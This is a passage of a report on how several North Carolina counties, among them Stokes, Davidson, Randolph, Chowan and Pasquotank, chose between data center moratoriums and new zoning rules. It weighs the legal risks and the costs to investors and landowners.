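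### Stokes decides to take its time

Stokes County, north of Forsyth, was in a dispute over Project Delta when its planning board recommended a six-month pause. The commissioners had approved a rezoning for the project in January against the board's advice. A legal challenge later voided the approval, and by July the developer was taking steps to reapply.

At the July meeting, Anne Harvey David told the commissioners that a brief pause was "the only reasonable course of action." Commissioner Sonya Cox replied that the board didn't need a formal pause and wouldn't be rushed into a decision on future proposals (Diaz, 2026, *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium*).

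Cox was right that commissioners can take their time over a rezoning without a moratorium. But residents still had a reason to want one. The board had already approved the project once, and a moratorium would have prevented it from doing so again for six months unless it first voted to end the moratorium.

### Davidson writes rules instead

Davidson County's commissioners were already divided when another moratorium proposal came up on September 28, and they agreed to revisit it (Ford, 2026, *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium*). Four weeks later, after hours of debate and heated public comment, they rejected a pause and adopted stricter rules (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). The zoning districts covered by the rules and the requirements for setbacks, noise, water and power are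 unconfirmed.

Randolph County, which adjoins Davidson to the east, made the same choice in early August, adopting data center rules without a pause. No company had applied to build a data center there. Data centers had been in the county's zoning code since a routine update in April 2024. The commissioners approved the rules unanimously after more than 30 people spoke, according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026).

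| Subject | Randolph's requirement | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A conditional rezoning, however the land is already zoned | An owner might call this a down-zoning |
| Distance | A study of effects on homes, schools, hospitals, parks and similar places within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment | A study radius doesn't keep equipment 1,000 feet away |
| Noise | No more than 60 decibels at the property line, or the level before construction if that was higher | Allows 60 decibels even where nights are much quieter |
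| Water | Closed-loop cooling, certified by an engineer, with daily water use and its source disclosed | The state building code may not let a county dictate the cooling system |
| Power | A connection to the existing grid before opening, with generators only for outages and up to four hours of testing a month | Sets no limit on the site's total demand |
| Closure | A bond or similar guarantee for the estimated cost of dismantling the site plus 10 percent, reviewed every five years | Depends on a good estimate |

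The power rule would prevent a company from opening a data center on gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection, as one did in Memphis. The testing limit of four hours a month still allows 48 hours of exhaust a year.

The noise rule requires an acoustic engineer to measure individual frequencies before construction, which should help identify a new hum later. But Brian Munley, a physician who lives in the county, told the board that noise surveys often leave out low-frequency sound. The fixed limit doesn't solve that problem.

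At least a dozen speakers wanted a moratorium, either in addition to the new rules or instead of them. Many also asked why the board didn't just ban data centers. County attorney Ben Morgan answered, "You cannot adopt an ordinance that says 'no data centers.'" He thought a court would probably overturn it. That is a good reason not to adopt a permanent ban, but it doesn't rule out a temporary pause.

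### What rules do that a pause can't

New rules apply to the next application and have no expiry date. The county doesn't need to justify a pause or finish its work before it ends. A company willing to meet the standards can apply at once, which answers the complaint that the county is closed to business.

A county that hurries risks getting the rules wrong. Randolph's commissioners added the conditional zoning requirement during the meeting. The requirement may be the most useful part of the package, because it lets them refuse a site they dislike, but nobody had much time to work out whether it reduced anyone's existing rights.

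Allowing too much can be harder to fix than allowing too little. Edgecombe adopted standards in November 2025 that allowed data centers by right, then needed a pause nine months later. If Davidson's new rules allow too much, its commissioners may need every affected owner's consent to tighten them.

During a pause, a county can hire an acoustic engineer, talk to its utilities and change draft rules before anyone has rights under them. But the pause achieves nothing lasting unless the county adopts the rules. Cherokee County, in the far west of the state, paused cryptocurrency mines to write a land use policy. The Cherokee Scout reported that the county dropped the policy and the pause ended while a data center in the community of Marble was expanding. Commissioner Dan Eichenbaum said the county attorney had advised against ordinances that could set the county against billion-dollar corporations.

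Neither approach helps much against a developer who has already filed a complete application, because state law usually lets that developer choose the rules in effect when it applied.

### Chowan approves a year by one vote

No company had proposed data centers in Chowan County when its commissioners discussed them in September. Commissioner Tony Shaffer, who said he had advised the Federal Reserve on the industry, said Loudoun County, Virginia, had managed data centers well and drew much of its income from them. He accepted that Chowan wouldn't match Loudoun's scale but said growth was "not necessarily bad if it's managed properly," according to Layton (2026), in *Chowan County commissioners weigh pros and cons of data centers*.

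Ellis Lawrence, another commissioner, warned of "huge" water and electrical problems. Vice chairman Larry McLaughlin thought the county had to get its ordinances ready whether or not a project came.

By mid-November, Shaffer had spoken with a Loudoun supervisor's office, which offered to arrange a tour. "I don't think we have to reinvent the wheel," he told the board, according to Albemarle Observer's *Residents talk to Chowan commissioners about data centers, Confederate monument* (2026). He wanted the county to learn from other places before deciding anything, which is the usual reason for a pause. But county officials can take a tour and copy good rules without pausing applications, especially if nobody is applying.

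On November 23, McLaughlin, Ron Cummings and Alton Lane voted for the one-year pause. Shaffer and the chairman, Bob Kirby, voted against it. Layton (2026) reports in *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers* that the commissioners had debated whether a year was too long and whether the pause could lead to a lawsuit. Their detailed arguments on these points are unconfirmed.

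The objection to the length has some support nearby. Edenton, Chowan's county seat, unanimously adopted a pause of only 60 days on November 10, as Albemarle Observer's *Edenton approves data center moratorium as residents call for stronger safeguards* (2026) reported. But Edenton's council members said they might extend it while they worked with the county on rules. Chowan's schedule uses the whole year, with four months of study, then drafting, workshops and planning board meetings, and a final ordinance in the last two months. A county that began with another county's rules could probably do the work faster.

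Chowan County planner Robert Daniel gave the best reply to the legal objection. The county's zoning ordinance doesn't mention data centers, so staff would have to fit one into an existing category or decide that none applied. "Either way, it's risky for the county," he said, presumably because a developer could challenge a refusal or neighbors could challenge an approval.

One speaker at the hearing argued that a pause wasn't urgent. Ed Stiver, who has worked in information technology for 30 years, said Chowan had no high-voltage lines, gas pipeline or robust fiber network. He estimated that a large site would need about 100 miles of new transmission line, and called that "a showstopper." He still wanted the county to update its ordinance before anyone filed a plan, with limits on sound and a 1,000-foot setback from homes. If he is right about the power lines, Chowan is unlikely to lose a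 project because of the pause, but the county could have written its rules without one.

### Two different legal risks

A county can face a lawsuit over a pause, and it can also receive an application that its rules don't deal with properly. The boards' debates often concentrated on the lawsuit. Many of the same facts make both problems worse:

| Situation in the county | Risk of a lawsuit over a pause | Risk of having no suitable rules |
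|---|---|---|
| Data centers are allowed by right | Higher, because owners lose a permitted use for a time | Higher, because the county must approve plans that meet the old standards |
| The ordinance doesn't mention data centers | Depends on how planners classify them | Higher, because staff have to improvise |
| Every likely site needs a rezoning | Lower | Lower, because commissioners can refuse |
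| A developer already has permits and has spent money | Higher | High, but a pause may come too late to help |
| No site has enough power | Lower, because few developers have a reason to sue | Lower for large projects |

Forsyth's by-right zoning gives it a higher risk of both a lawsuit and an unwanted application. The attorney's warning was a reason to draft a pause carefully or write new rules quickly, but the county could still receive an unwanted application after the proposal failed. Chowan had little risk of a lawsuit from a known developer, though its ordinance did not address data centers and so left planners without standards. Pitt's lawsuit risk looks more like Chowan's because no developer has come forward, but an application is more plausible in Pitt, which has a larger city and better prospects for industry.

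A Texas case shows that a county without clear power to adopt a pause can face a large lawsuit. Hill County's commissioners voted 3-2 for a pause of up to a year. A developer sued for $100 million, and two weeks after the vote the commissioners unanimously rescinded the pause and adopted a checklist for developers, the Texas Tribune reported. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the board, had said "it's illegal" during the hearing on the pause, according to the developer's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). When Hood County considered a pause, a state senator also warned that Texas counties had no authority to adopt one, according to the Texas Tribune.

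State law gives North Carolina counties that authority, so a developer would have to show that the county used it improperly or that its own project was exempt. Chatham's developer had a strong claim to an exemption because the county had already confirmed in writing that a data center was allowed.

A county that doesn't adopt a pause can also be sued. Stokes County was sued for approving Project Delta. According to North Carolina Health News (2026), opponents alleged that the commissioners had rezoned the land without the safeguards and analysis that state law requires. David, who later asked the board for a pause, was a lawyer for the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, which announced the suit.

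A permanent ban is probably riskier than a pause. On November 16, Pasquotank County's commissioners adopted a new unified development ordinance that prohibited data centers, then approved a one-year pause at the same meeting because staff doubted the ban would survive. County manager Sparty Hammett called the ban "the most politically appealing" option but not the best protection for residents. *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium* (Layton, 2026) reports that he relied on guidance from Adam Lovelady of the UNC School of Government, who answered "likely no" to the question of whether counties could simply ban data centers. Hammett said zoning lets a county decide where and how a use may operate, but not eliminate the whole category.

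Pasquotank's new pause replaced one from May, so the county could go 18 months without accepting data center applications. That is harder to defend than a single year, though the county can at least point to the analysis Lovelady published in September as something new.

### Investors and landowners

Republican state representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely made the economic case against pauses in an April opinion article. They accepted that residents deserved answers about energy, water and noise, but argued that pauses would make the state miss out. "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," they wrote, as quoted by Carolina Journal. They suggested the infrastructure might go to Virginia or overseas, and that Americans' data could be stored in China.

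Opponents of a pause are probably right that some projects would move. Their national security argument is weaker against a single county's pause, because a company that can't build in Pitt for a year can try another county or state before looking abroad. Pitt would lose the tax revenue and construction work from any project that never came back.

The best local evidence of a developer leaving is the company that gave up on Edgecombe for "friendlier communities," but it left before that county's pause began. Developers also had difficulty in Forsyth and Stokes, which refused a pause. Project Iron Spur lost after a six-month public fight. Project Delta won a rezoning in January but was preparing to reapply in July. An investor might prefer a county with clear rules and a fixed end date for its pause to either of those, provided the county finishes on time.

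Chowan's commissioners also discussed whether a pause would unfairly restrict landowners. The reply was that the hearing was about allowing time to write regulations and wouldn't decide any particular project. That doesn't fully address the concerns of an owner who has a buyer now.

Suppose a developer offers $16 million for 400 acres that would sell for $3.2 million as farmland. If the buyer waits a year, the owner loses a year's interest on the extra $12.8 million, about $640,000 at 5 percent. If the buyer goes elsewhere, the owner may lose the whole $12.8 million. The loss is most unfair where the zoning already allowed a data center, and less so on farmland, where the owner was hoping for a rezoning that the commissioners never had to grant.

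Rural Hall residents feared that a data center would lower the value of their own property, and a homeowner who can hear its fans at night can't get the quiet back by waiting a year. Neither side has yet shown how large its losses would be, because no one has documented a sale lost to any of these four proposed pauses or a fall in home values.
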